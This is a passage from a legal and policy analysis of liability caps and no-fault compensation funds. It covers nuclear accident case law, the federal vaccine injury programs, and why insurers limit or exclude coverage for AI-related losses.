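Suppose a plant releases radiation at 90 percent of the legal limit, and a cheap filter would cut that to 10 percent. A jury applying ordinary negligence law could find that the operator should have installed the filter. But under the Third Circuit's rule, the operator has met its duty by staying under the limit, and a neighbor who develops cancer has no negligence claim, even if the neighbor can prove that the radiation caused it.

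A nuclear plant worker in Illinois sued the utility Commonwealth Edison over radiation exposure, and the trial court ruled for the company without a trial. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the ruling, holding that federal regulations were the sole measure of the company's duty (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1994).

At Three Mile Island the rule helped the residents. The companies admitted that radioactive material at the plant's boundary had exceeded the limit, and the court held that this was enough to establish a breach of duty, so residents did not have to show that the excess had reached their own homes. But every plaintiff still had to prove exposure to radiation from the accident, an injury, and a causal link between them. The companies' evidence placed the excess radiation only over the plant's island, the river and some uninhabited islands nearby.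 According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, the residents eventually lost because they could not show that they had received a large enough dose. The waiver would not have solved this problem, because it never relieves victims of proving causation.

The waiver's more generous time limit might have helped some of the 42 people who lost because they filed too late. They had sued in Mississippi, which allowed six years to file a claim, because Pennsylvania allowed only two. In 1988 Congress required courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, even in pending cases. The Third Circuit therefore applied Pennsylvania's deadline and barred all 42 claims, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1996).

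Appeals courts no longer agree about the standard of care. In *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corp.* (2024), where the plaintiffs blamed their cancers on radioactive waste near St. Louis, the Eighth Circuit held that federal dose limits did not displace Missouri's standard. Compared with the contrary rulings, this decision is easier to reconcile with *Silkwood*, where a majority of the Supreme Court accepted that damages under state law could hold a nuclear company to a standard that federal regulators had not set.

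### Cook v. Rockwell and claims too small for the Act

Some losses still don't meet the low threshold for a nuclear incident, and courts disagree about whether people with those losses can sue under state law instead. The dispute arose from Rocky Flats, a government nuclear weapons plant 16 miles from Denver. Dow Chemical and then Rockwell International ran the plant until 1989, when FBI agents raided it and found evidence of environmental crimes. Workers had mishandled radioactive waste for years, contaminating nearby soil and water. When the news emerged, neighboring property lost much of its value.

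Property owners sued in 1990, and a jury ruled for them in 2006. It awarded $177 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Interest for the delay added $549 million, bringing the total to $926 million.

The companies appealed, arguing that there had been no nuclear incident. They said the Act requires damage to property or loss of its use, and that neither contamination alone nor a lower sale price was enough. In 2010 the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado, agreed and set aside the judgment. The owners then dropped their claim under the Act. Because the jury had already found a nuisance, they asked for judgment under Colorado nuisance law, which protects people from substantial and unreasonable interference with their property.

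The companies replied that anyone who alleged a nuclear incident and failed to prove it could recover nothing under any law. Gorsuch (2015), then an appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, rejected this argument in *Cook, et al v. Rockwell International, et al*. He found that the companies had raised it too late and that nothing in the Act barred a state claim for a lesser harm. Courts presume that Congress does not displace state tort law unless it does so clearly, and he saw no reason why Congress would guarantee payment for large losses while forbidding it for small ones.

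Gorsuch also noted that the verdict, even with punitive damages and interest, came to only 7.29 percent of the $12.7 billion cap for government contractors. He reasoned that a claim of this size did not raise the concerns that had led Congress to limit liability.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2011. It held that allowing state claims for lesser harms would circumvent the federal scheme. A judge who disagreed pointed out that this rule could leave victims of another accident like Three Mile Island with nothing.

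Dow Chemical and Rockwell International's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2015), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, argued that most appeals courts treated the Act as the only way to recover money for radiation injuries. The companies said Congress had created a single federal action in 1988 to replace scattered state lawsuits, and that plaintiffs should not be able to relabel a failed federal claim. This fairly describes why Congress acted, but a rule about where people sue need not eliminate claims that fall outside the Act. The companies settled for $375 million in 2016, and the appeals courts' disagreement remained unresolved.

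### What actually reduced the awards

These cases make it possible to compare the effect of the cap with that of the other rules.

| Claimants | Result in court | Cap at the time | What reduced or blocked payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen Silkwood's estate | $10.5 million from the jury | $560 million, but the Act did not cover the plant | Workers' compensation law |
| Three Mile Island residents claiming health damage | Nothing | $560 million | Lack of proof of a sufficient dose, and for 42 people a filing deadline |
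| Illinois plant worker | Nothing | At least $7 billion by the 1994 ruling | Federal dose limits as the standard of care |
| Rocky Flats property owners | $926 million judgment, later set aside | $12.7 billion in 2015 | The definition of a nuclear incident, until the owners relied on state law alone |

The cap explains none of these results. Even the Rocky Flats judgment could have been 13 times larger without reaching it.

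The Act's other rules also explain only some of the lost cases. Most of the Three Mile Island residents would probably have lost under ordinary Pennsylvania law, because it too required proof that radiation had caused their illnesses. The rules clearly made a difference for the 42 people who missed Pennsylvania's deadline. The federal standard of care also denied the Illinois worker the chance to persuade a jury that the company should have done more than the regulations required.

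The 1988 limit on punitive damages could reduce a small claimant's award the most. Punitive damages made up 95 percent of the Silkwood verdict and more than half of the Rocky Flats award before interest. In a comparable case today, a defendant protected by the limit would not have to pay that part of the award, even if the total were far below the cap.

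## How vaccine injury funds replace ordinary lawsuits

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program handles claims that would otherwise be ordinary lawsuits. It pays each person at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, even if very few people are hurt, but has no cap on its total payments. Nuclear liability law, by contrast, caps the total for an accident, and that cap has never reduced anyone's award. The vaccine program also shields manufacturers from many suits. In return, injured people do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and a fund financed by a vaccine tax pays their awards and their lawyers.

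A second federal program covers vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, including COVID-19 vaccines. It gives companies stronger protection and has paid very few claims.

### Why vaccine makers left the market

Few people sued over vaccine injuries before the 1970s. In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom traces the later rise in lawsuits to several events. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Anita Reyes, who caught polio as an infant shortly after receiving Wyeth's polio vaccine and was almost completely paralyzed. The court saw a strong argument for making the manufacturer bear such losses as a cost of doing business, even if it had done nothing wrong. In 1976, 45 million Americans received a swine flu shot that caused a form of paralysis in a small proportion of them, and the flu turned out not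 to be very dangerous. In 1982 a television documentary claimed that the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, could do devastating harm to children.

Plaintiffs filed nine product liability suits against DTP vaccine manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Engstrom cites a lower count of 144 suits over all vaccines in 1985, still six times the number in 1980.

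Wyeth stopped making its whooping cough vaccine in June 1984. Connaught Laboratories announced the same decision six months later and blamed the cost of liability insurance. That left Lederle Laboratories as the only domestic producer, and Lederle was having production problems. In December the Centers for Disease Control asked doctors to postpone booster shots for older children so that there would be enough vaccine for infants. The wholesale price of DTP, the combined vaccine that covers whooping cough, rose by more than 6,000 percent between 1970 and 1987.

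The companies had an interest in making the crisis look as bad as possible. Lederle's president told Congress that plaintiffs in DTP lawsuits were demanding 200 times the company's annual sales of the vaccine, but courts often award much less than plaintiffs ask for. Connaught resumed sales in April 1985, more than a year before Congress acted, so at least one company was willing to sell the vaccine without legal protection. Still, by 1986 only two companies made the DTP vaccine, and the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine each had a single manufacturer, so one more withdrawal could have left millions of children unprotected.

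Parents were unhappy with the courts too. Many lost because they could not identify which company had made their child's dose, or could not prove that the vaccine was defective or had caused the injury. Those who won often waited years. Congress therefore passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 both to keep manufacturers in the market and to get money to injured children more easily.

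### One claim, from petition to payment

Suppose a routine vaccine leaves a child with $1 million in economic losses and $2 million in pain and suffering, the same losses as the child who was burned after following a smart speaker's advice.

Her parents cannot sue the manufacturer for more than $1,000 until they have gone through the program. They file a petition in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), not the company. Congress gave these cases to a dedicated office within that court, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). The office's eight special masters work much like judges, without a jury.

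The special master first looks at the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the injuries that the law presumes each vaccine can cause. The Table covers 14 injuries and 16 types of vaccine, and sets a period in which the first symptom must appear. Chronic arthritis, for example, is listed only for vaccines that contain rubella. If the child's injury is on the Table and began within the set period, her parents do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. HHS can defeat the claim only by showing that something else more likely than not caused the injury.

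If the injury is not on the Table, or began outside the listed period, the parents must prove that the vaccine caused it, usually with medical records and expert witnesses. Proving this can be as hard as in an ordinary lawsuit, but they do not have to show that the vaccine was defective or that the manufacturer was careless.

Most successful claims are resolved without a contested decision. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the part of HHS that runs the program, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that among petitions filed from 2006 through 2024 that ended in compensation, HHS conceded 36 percent and settled 59 percent. Special masters and judges decided the other 5 percent. A settlement does not mean that HHS accepts that the vaccine caused the injury, since both sides may want to avoid the cost and risk of a hearing.

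If the child wins, the program pays all $1 million of her economic losses but only $250,000 of the $2 million for pain, so she receives $1.25 million instead of $3 million. The program also pays her lawyer, who may not take a share of the award. It usually pays the lawyer even if the claim fails, as long as the claim was reasonable to bring.

Her parents can accept the decision and give up the right to sue, or reject it and sue the manufacturer. If the special master rules against them, they can also appeal to a judge of the Court of Federal Claims and then to a federal appeals court.

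### The vaccine tax and the limits on awards

The money comes from an excise tax of $0.75 for each disease that a dose prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25. The tax creates a compensation pool before anyone is hurt, whereas nuclear operators pay into theirs only after an accident.

The award rules cap compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 and set the payment for a death at $250,000 (HRSA, 2025). The total award has no cap, and medical costs for a severely disabled child can reach millions of dollars.

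Congress has never adjusted either amount for inflation. The federal consumer price index averaged about 110 in 1986 and about 322 in 2025, so prices have nearly tripled. Each amount would now have to be about $735,000 to buy what $250,000 bought when Congress passed the Act.

A shortage of money does not explain this. The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a review by a health policy research organization. That would cover almost 15 years of expenses at the 2025 rate. That year, the fund earned $169 million in interest and collected $131 million in vaccine taxes. Raising the limits would require a new law, and the bills to do so have stalled.

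The limits reduce awards most for people whose main loss is not financial. An adult who has a painful injury but quickly returns to work may have small medical bills and no lost wages, so pain and suffering could be nearly the whole claim. When a young child dies, there are few bills, and the family receives $250,000.

### Bruesewitz and the right to sue

The parents of Hannah Bruesewitz found that the right to reject an award and sue is worth less than it appears. Hannah was six months old when she began having seizures, within 24 hours of a DTP vaccination in April 1992. She had more than 100 over the next month, and doctors later diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents filed a petition in April 1995. A special master denied it in December 2002, although the program paid $126,800 toward their legal costs.

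They rejected the decision and sued in Pennsylvania in 2005. They mainly argued that the vaccine was defectively designed, meaning the company should have made a safer version. The outcome depended on a clause of the 1986 Act that protects manufacturers from liability for "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings.

In February 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the family by six votes to two. Justice Scalia reasoned that a company could always avoid a side effect by selling a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient. If juries could consider alternative designs, he argued, no side effect would count as unavoidable, and the clause would protect no manufacturer. He also noted that product liability law recognizes defects of manufacture, warning and design, but the Act mentions only the first two.

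Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, read the clause more narrowly. In her view, a side effect was unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design would have prevented it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. Scalia objected that judges would have no way to decide how much extra cost was too much. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because courts make similar judgments about other products. He argued more persuasively from the Act's purpose that manufacturers, who paid for the fund through the tax, would have gained little from it if every unhappy claimant could still bring a design suit.

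The decision made part of the program an immunity from lawsuits. People can still sue over a contaminated or badly made batch, or over inadequate warnings. But a company that followed federal rules and warned the patient's doctor is generally protected from warning claims unless the plaintiff has clear and convincing evidence of negligence or serious misconduct. A company that followed the rules also does not have to pay punitive damages unless it committed fraud or similar wrongdoing.

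A family whose petition to the vaccine injury fund fails may have no other way to get compensation, even if the vaccine could have been designed more safely. A similar rule for AI would bar lawsuits like the one blaming ChatGPT's design for a woman's suicide.

### What the program has paid

From 1988 to August 1, 2026, people filed about 30,100 petitions. By then the program had decided 26,670 of them and compensated 13,310, about half of those decided. It had paid about $5.7 billion, including $5.0 billion to claimants and $650 million to lawyers. Most petitions now involve the influenza vaccine, which adults receive in large numbers.

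KFF calculates that the share of decisions favoring the claimant rose from 28 percent in fiscal years 2006 to 2015 to 77 percent in the following decade. The earlier figure includes thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism. Special masters considered the main theories together, found no link, and dismissed more than 4,300 petitions of all kinds in 2011 and 2012 as they cleared the backlog. The later figure reflects claims for shoulder injuries caused by badly placed injections. HHS added these injuries to the Table in 2017, and they are easier to prove and usually less serious.

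Awards have become smaller as a result, and legal fees now take a larger share of the money:

| Fiscal year | Awards paid | Average award | Lawyers' share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 88 | $605,000 | 3% |
| 2000 | 136 | $926,000 | 4% |
| 2014 | 365 | $554,000 | 10% |
| 2025 | 1,037 | $138,000 | 31% |

The figures in the table exclude the government's own costs. They show that the program now pays many modest claims, and a lawyer's work on a modest claim can cost almost as much as on a large one.

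Decisions take two to three years on average, although the Act requires special masters to rule within 240 days, with limited exceptions. The delays are partly because Congress fixed the number of special masters at eight. People filed an average of 466 petitions a year from 2005 to 2014 and 1,238 a year from 2015 to 2025, so new cases per special master rose from about 58 a year to 155.

### The program for emergency vaccines

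The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act) covers products used against threats such as pandemic influenza, anthrax and COVID-19. Congress feared that companies would refuse to supply vaccines and drugs in an emergency if they could be sued, so it gave manufacturers and distributors immunity from almost all claims, with a narrow exception for willful misconduct. It also created the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) for people who suffer serious injuries from these products.

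A person injured by an emergency vaccine has one year from the date of vaccination to file, while the regular vaccine program allows three years from the first symptom. Someone who falls ill 13 months after an emergency vaccine can miss the deadline before having any reason to claim. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, the injury must also be serious, and medical records must support the conclusion that the product directly caused it.

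HRSA staff decide the claim without a hearing. A person who loses can ask the agency to reconsider but cannot take the decision to court. The CICP pays death benefits, lost income and medical costs that insurance has not covered. It does not pay for pain and suffering or for a lawyer. No tax funds the program, so it depends on money that Congress appropriates.

The $3 million claim shows how far these arrangements differ:

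| | Who decides | What she must prove | Most she can receive | Who pays her lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawsuit | Judge or jury | Causation, plus fault or a defect | $3 million, or less in states that limit damages | She does, usually from the award |
| Nuclear accident claim | Federal court | Causation, and sometimes fault | $3 million, unless all claims together exceed about $16 billion | She does, usually from the award |
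| Vaccine program | Special master | A listed injury, or causation | $1.25 million | The program |
| CICP | HRSA staff | A serious injury directly caused by the product | $1 million, minus bills that insurance paid | She does |

The CICP received 491 claims in its first decade and more than 13,000 during the COVID-19 pandemic. By June 2024, it had decided only a quarter of all its claims, according to GAO's *COVID-19* report. By June 1, 2026, it had decided 8,004 of 14,760 claims, found 149 eligible, less than 2 percent of those decided, and paid 90 people, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

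The agency had paid 60 claims for COVID-19 products and denied 7,298, according to National Daily's *U.S. pays four additional COVID-19 vaccine injury victims, thousands still denied*. KFF found that 60 of the program's 81 payments for all products by early 2026 were below $10,000, although one person with a rare clotting disorder received $5.9 million.

The CICP could have a low success rate without rejecting good claims. Americans received more than 670 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and some people would have fallen ill soon afterward by coincidence. HRSA denied other claims because people did not send the required medical records. But outsiders cannot tell how many of the rejected claims were valid, because the agency does not publish its reasons in individual cases and no court reviews its decisions. In the vaccine program, by contrast, a claimant who disagrees with a special master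 can ask a judge to look at the evidence.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, said in 2025 that the vaccine program had become a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption". KFF notes that he gave no evidence. He promised to overhaul the program and has argued that it should cover more conditions, including autism, which research has not linked to vaccines. Some of his allies want to add as many as 300 conditions to the Table.

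Health secretary Kennedy can propose changes to the Vaccine Injury Table without Congress, but he must first give an advisory commission at least 90 days to review them and then allow 180 days for public comment. The Table still listed 14 injuries in October 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. That month he announced a research effort that includes a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination, and he proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries. Neither measure changes who can receive compensation.

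Changes to vaccine recommendations could matter more, because the program covers vaccines that the CDC recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. In January 2026 the CDC dropped its universal recommendations for several childhood vaccines, including the influenza vaccine. In March a federal court blocked key parts of the new schedule.

HHS's main planned change to the CICP is an injury table for COVID-19 products, which would help claimants because people with listed injuries would no longer have to prove causation individually. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported in July that the department would propose the rule in November 2026 and take comments until January 2027. The table would probably include vaccines linked to myocarditis, a heart inflammation that is a rare risk, particularly for young men.

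A broader bill in Congress would have moved COVID-19 vaccines into the regular vaccine program, added special masters and tied the award limits to inflation. It did not advance, and under current law COVID-19 vaccines stay in the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) through 2029.

The dispute over the Table exposes a weakness in any fund that relies on a list of accepted injuries. If the list is too short, people with genuine injuries have to argue about causation just as they would have in court. If officials add common conditions without good evidence, the fund could run out of money. A mistake in the Table affects every claim of that kind, not just one case as a court's mistake about causation would.

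### Whether claimants get a fair exchange

Engstrom's study is the most detailed criticism of how the vaccine program works. She obtained thousands of pages of transcripts from meetings of its advisory commission and compared the program's record over almost three decades with what Congress had promised. Special masters often treated similar claims differently. Cases frequently took years, and on average the program took longer to reach a decision than ordinary courts took to reach a judgment. After a claimant won, working out the size of the award tended to add another year or two.

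She attributes these problems partly to the difficulty of proving what caused an illness. Removing the question of fault helps little if the parties still need experts to argue about causation. Officials also have to decide which injuries the program covers, and lawyers on both sides tend to handle claims like ordinary lawsuits. She found similar problems in workers' compensation, state no-fault car insurance, and Florida's and Virginia's funds for babies with birth-related brain injuries.

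No-fault systems have done better outside the United States. New Zealand's scheme for car accidents is widely regarded as a success, while several American states repealed theirs. Engstrom suspects that the difference comes from American legal culture and from New Zealand's stronger social services, which leave an accident fund with less to pay for. If she is right, a well-designed statute may not be enough to make such a fund quick and simple in the United States.

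Her evidence does not show that injured people would do better without the program, and she says she can rarely show that it performs worse than ordinary courts on similar claims. Average times are also hard to compare, because many people with vaccine injuries would never find a lawyer willing to take their case to court. The law professor Dorit Reiss (2015) defends the program in *"A Dose of Reality" Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP*. Claims have succeeded more often since 2015, which has strengthened the defenders' case, but the delays remain.

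The program's clearest advantage for small claims is probably that it pays legal fees. A lawyer who works for a third of the award has little reason to spend years on a $50,000 shoulder injury, especially if the case requires medical experts. The program has paid lawyers more than 6,300 times for work on failed petitions. This encourages some weak claims, but it also lets people test a reasonable claim without risking their savings.

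Nobody can say how many manufacturers would have left the market without liability protection, because no comparable group of vaccines went without it after 1986. Connaught's return suggests that higher prices might have kept some companies in business. However, public health officials could not easily wait to find out, because even a temporary shortage can lead to outbreaks. The program has since grown from 6 vaccines to 16, and companies distributed more than 5.6 billion doses of covered vaccines between 2006 and 2024.

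Whether the child with $3 million in losses gains from the exchange depends on her chance of winning the kind of lawsuit that the Act displaced. Suppose her injury is on the Table, so the program is certain to pay her $1.25 million, and a lawyer in an ordinary suit would take a third of any award. Winning in court would leave her with $2 million, so on average she would do better there only if her chance of winning were above about 63 percent. Many vaccine plaintiffs in the 1980s had much weaker cases than that. In a state that limits noneconomic damages to $500,000, even a successful suit would leave her with only $1 million, which is less than the program would pay.

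If Congress had adjusted the pain and suffering limit for inflation, the program would pay her about $1.74 million. She would then need about an 87 percent chance of winning to prefer a lawsuit.

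## Why insurers limit what they will cover for AI

Nuclear companies told Congress in the 1950s that they could not buy enough liability insurance, and a vaccine maker that left the market in 1984 blamed the cost of such insurance. AI developers now face a similar shortage. One argument for capping their liability is that insurers would then offer more coverage, but whether they would depends on why they offer so little now.

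### When 10,000 policies share one defect

Suppose an insurer sells policies to 10,000 companies that use AI. Each company has a 1 percent chance this year of an accident that costs $1 million, and its policy would pay the full amount. If the accidents are independent, so that one makes another no more likely, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is small:

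√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $10 million

Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use the same model, and the only danger is a hidden defect in it. There is a 1 percent chance that the defect appears this year and costs every company $1 million. Each company faces the same risk as before, and the insurer's expected cost is still $100 million. But it will pay either nothing or $10 billion, and the standard deviation is 100 times larger:

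√(0.01 × 0.99) × $10 billion ≈ $1 billion

An insurer has to hold enough money to pay claims in a bad year. Suppose it wants to be able to pay in all but one year in a thousand, and the investors who supply the extra money want a return of 10 percent a year. Apart from the insurer's other costs, premiums have to cover the expected claims and that return.

| | Independent accidents | One shared defect |
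|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | About $10 million | About $1 billion |
| Money needed for a bad year | About $130 million | $10 billion |
| Part supplied by investors | About $27 million | $9 billion |
| Annual premium per company | About $10,300 | $100,000 |

Few companies would pay $100,000 a year for a 1 percent chance of receiving $1 million. Selling more policies would not lower the price if a shared defect could trigger every claim at once. If claims were independent, growing from 10,000 policies to 40,000 would reduce the standard deviation from 10 percent of expected claims to 5 percent. With a shared defect, that ratio would not fall as the insurer sold more policies, and the worst case would grow to $40 billion.

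Real AI risks lie between these extremes, but even a little correlation makes an insurer's total losses vary much more. If the shared defect accounted for only a tenth of each company's risk, the standard deviation would still be about $310 million.

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). A defect in one model could harm many users at once, though not necessarily all of them, because they give the models different tasks and add different safeguards. Ordinary software has already caused such widespread losses. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and estimates of the damage in the United States run to tens of billions of dollars. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford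 a mistake by one AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

### The Berliner criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applied them to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and other content) and found that it fails three.

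| Criterion | What an insurer looks for | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Untested systems may fail systematically |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | Fails: one error could disrupt many businesses |
| Average loss | A manageable, predictable claim | Fails: claims could be large and are hard to estimate |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate the odds | There is little history so far |
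| Information asymmetry | Knowledge close to the customer's own | Fails: insurers cannot easily check how customers use AI |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers costs and attracts buyers | Uncertainty may make coverage too expensive for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Coverage that society accepts | Some uses produce harmful or biased content |
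| Legal permissibility | Clear and settled law | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's research organization, published this assessment and acknowledged that such ratings are "inherently subjective". It also found that older AI systems built for narrow tasks, such as classifying data, meet the criteria fairly well.

The judgment on average loss is the most debatable. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) lists four cases to show how widely losses vary: 812 Canadian dollars for an Air Canada chatbot's false statement, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who used fake video of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These cases have little in common. Arup's loss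 came from fraud, and the Google figure is only what the plaintiff is demanding. Insurers could price these risks separately, as they do fire and theft, so the wide range does not show that any one of them is uninsurable.

Information asymmetry is harder to solve. An insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones has to charge both the same price. The careful ones may decide the price is too high and drop out, leaving the insurer with the careless ones. Economists call this adverse selection. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, businesses that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in coverage. That is consistent with adverse selection, although a bad experience could also make a careful company want insurance.

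Insurers can learn some of what they need by testing AI models. Researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from several similarly capable models got very different results, which Trout and colleagues attribute largely to the developers' safeguards. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, therefore considers the lack of past claims a smaller obstacle than many people assume. Nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s, but their estimate of about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation proved roughly right, whereas a government study had estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout worries more about how quickly AI changes, since a customer's risk could change greatly before its policy is due for renewal.

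### How much coverage companies can buy

Some policies explicitly cover AI losses, others exclude them, and many don't mention AI. Insurers call the last case silent coverage. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 it accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

A customer may not learn whether silent coverage protects it until it makes a claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction. Those suits did not concern generative AI, but they show how a company can discover a gap in its coverage only after being sued.

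Explicit AI coverage is available in modest amounts. CSIS reports that Armilla AI, a specialist insurance agency, offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million through Aon. That amount would pay 100 claims the size of the burned child's $3 million claim, but only a fifth of a settlement like Anthropic's and 0.15 percent of the losses in the $200 billion disaster.

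Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its settlement from its own funds, according to Tufts Now. Both companies have also explored setting up captives, which are insurers that a company owns and funds to cover its own losses. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it brings in no outside money unless it buys reinsurance.

Many conventional insurers are preparing to withdraw coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced an exclusion for general liability policies. It removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests by April, CSIS reports. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims that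 involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose coverage because a plaintiff mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury.

An insurer that has approval for an exclusion may not use it. AIG obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use an exclusion. It is therefore too early to say how much coverage businesses will lose when they renew their policies.

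For people with routine injuries, these exclusions could matter more than the shortage of catastrophe coverage. Suppose a hardware store's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes cause $3 million in losses. The store has $500,000 in assets and a $5 million liability policy. The customer can recover the full $3 million if the policy applies, but only the store's $500,000 if it excludes generative AI.

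The store may not be able to recover the rest from the company that supplied the model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what OpenAI owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. The injured person never agreed to those terms and could sue OpenAI directly, but would have to prove a case against it. A statutory cap in the billions would not restore the store's insurance coverage.

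### Abraham and Sharkey's case for optimism

The insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that concerns about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that insurers sell small amounts of explicit coverage. Cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They recommend considering each category of AI liability separately, because a problem with one need not affect the others. For example, insurers might readily cover bodily injuries but remain wary of copyright claims.

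Recent events partly support them. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven of its products. But the new standard exclusion applies to bodily injury and property damage, which insurers have long experience covering.

CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that businesses are adopting AI too quickly to wait that long. It also argues that a defect in a widely used model could spread losses more broadly than a typical data breach. The CrowdStrike outage weakens that contrast, because it showed that ordinary software can also fail in many places at once. Bill Pieroni of the technology company DXC raises a different objection in Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI*. He said that insurers could "wall that off" when they moved cyber risks into separate policies, but that AI is harder to separate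 because it could contribute to claims under almost any policy.

Abraham and Sharkey are more persuasive about routine injuries than about catastrophes. Insurers already know how to pay for a burned child or a damaged building, and they can learn how often AI causes such losses. The growth of cyber insurance does not show that insurers could pay for a $200 billion disaster. Trout and colleagues believe that individual businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI coverage by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards, but they expect private insurers to offer virtually nothing for catastrophes above $50 billion.

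Many of the people warning about a shortage have a stake in the proposed solutions:

- AIUC, which sells AI insurance, employs Trout and several of his coauthors on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Others work for Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, Anthropic and OpenAI. Trout says he completed the research behind his own article before joining AIUC, without its funding.
- Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, sponsored the CSIS study, which recommends them. One of Trout's coauthors also works for Fathom.
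- The Geneva Association represents an industry that could profit from new AI policies. More than 90 percent of the businesses it surveyed wanted AI coverage, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. The association itself called that willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advised caution.

The sources also overlap. Kalinich, whom CSIS quotes on the shortage, is a coauthor of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and his employer arranged OpenAI's coverage. These interests are a reason to be cautious about forecasts of demand and about claims that the market needs a particular kind of government help. They cast little doubt on the exclusions, which insurers have to file with state regulators.

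### What a cap adds to a policy limit

A liability cap can help an insurer by limiting its worst-case loss, which reduces the money it has to hold and therefore the premium it has to charge. But a policy limit already does this. Leaving aside legal defense costs, an insurer pays the smallest of three amounts: the damages its customer owes, the policy limit, and any liability cap.

If a developer with $500 million of insurance causes the $200 billion disaster, its insurers pay $500 million whether or not the law caps the developer's liability at $15 billion. Similarly, insurers of nuclear power in 1957 had agreed to risk $60 million, so the $560 million liability cap did not reduce their largest possible loss.

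A liability cap can matter to an insurer that covers many companies harmed or sued because of the same event, since the limits of all their policies add up. In the example of 10,000 policies exposed to the same defect, a law could cap the companies' combined liability at $2 billion, but the insurer could reduce its worst-case loss by the same amount by lowering each policy's limit to $200,000.

| | Insurer's worst case | Annual premium per company | Insurance for each $1 million loss | Who bears the rest |
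|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million policies, no cap | $10 billion | $100,000 | $1 million | Nobody |
| $1 million policies, $2 billion cap | $2 billion | $20,000 | $200,000 | The victim |
| $200,000 policies, no cap | $2 billion | $20,000 | $200,000 | The company, if it can pay |

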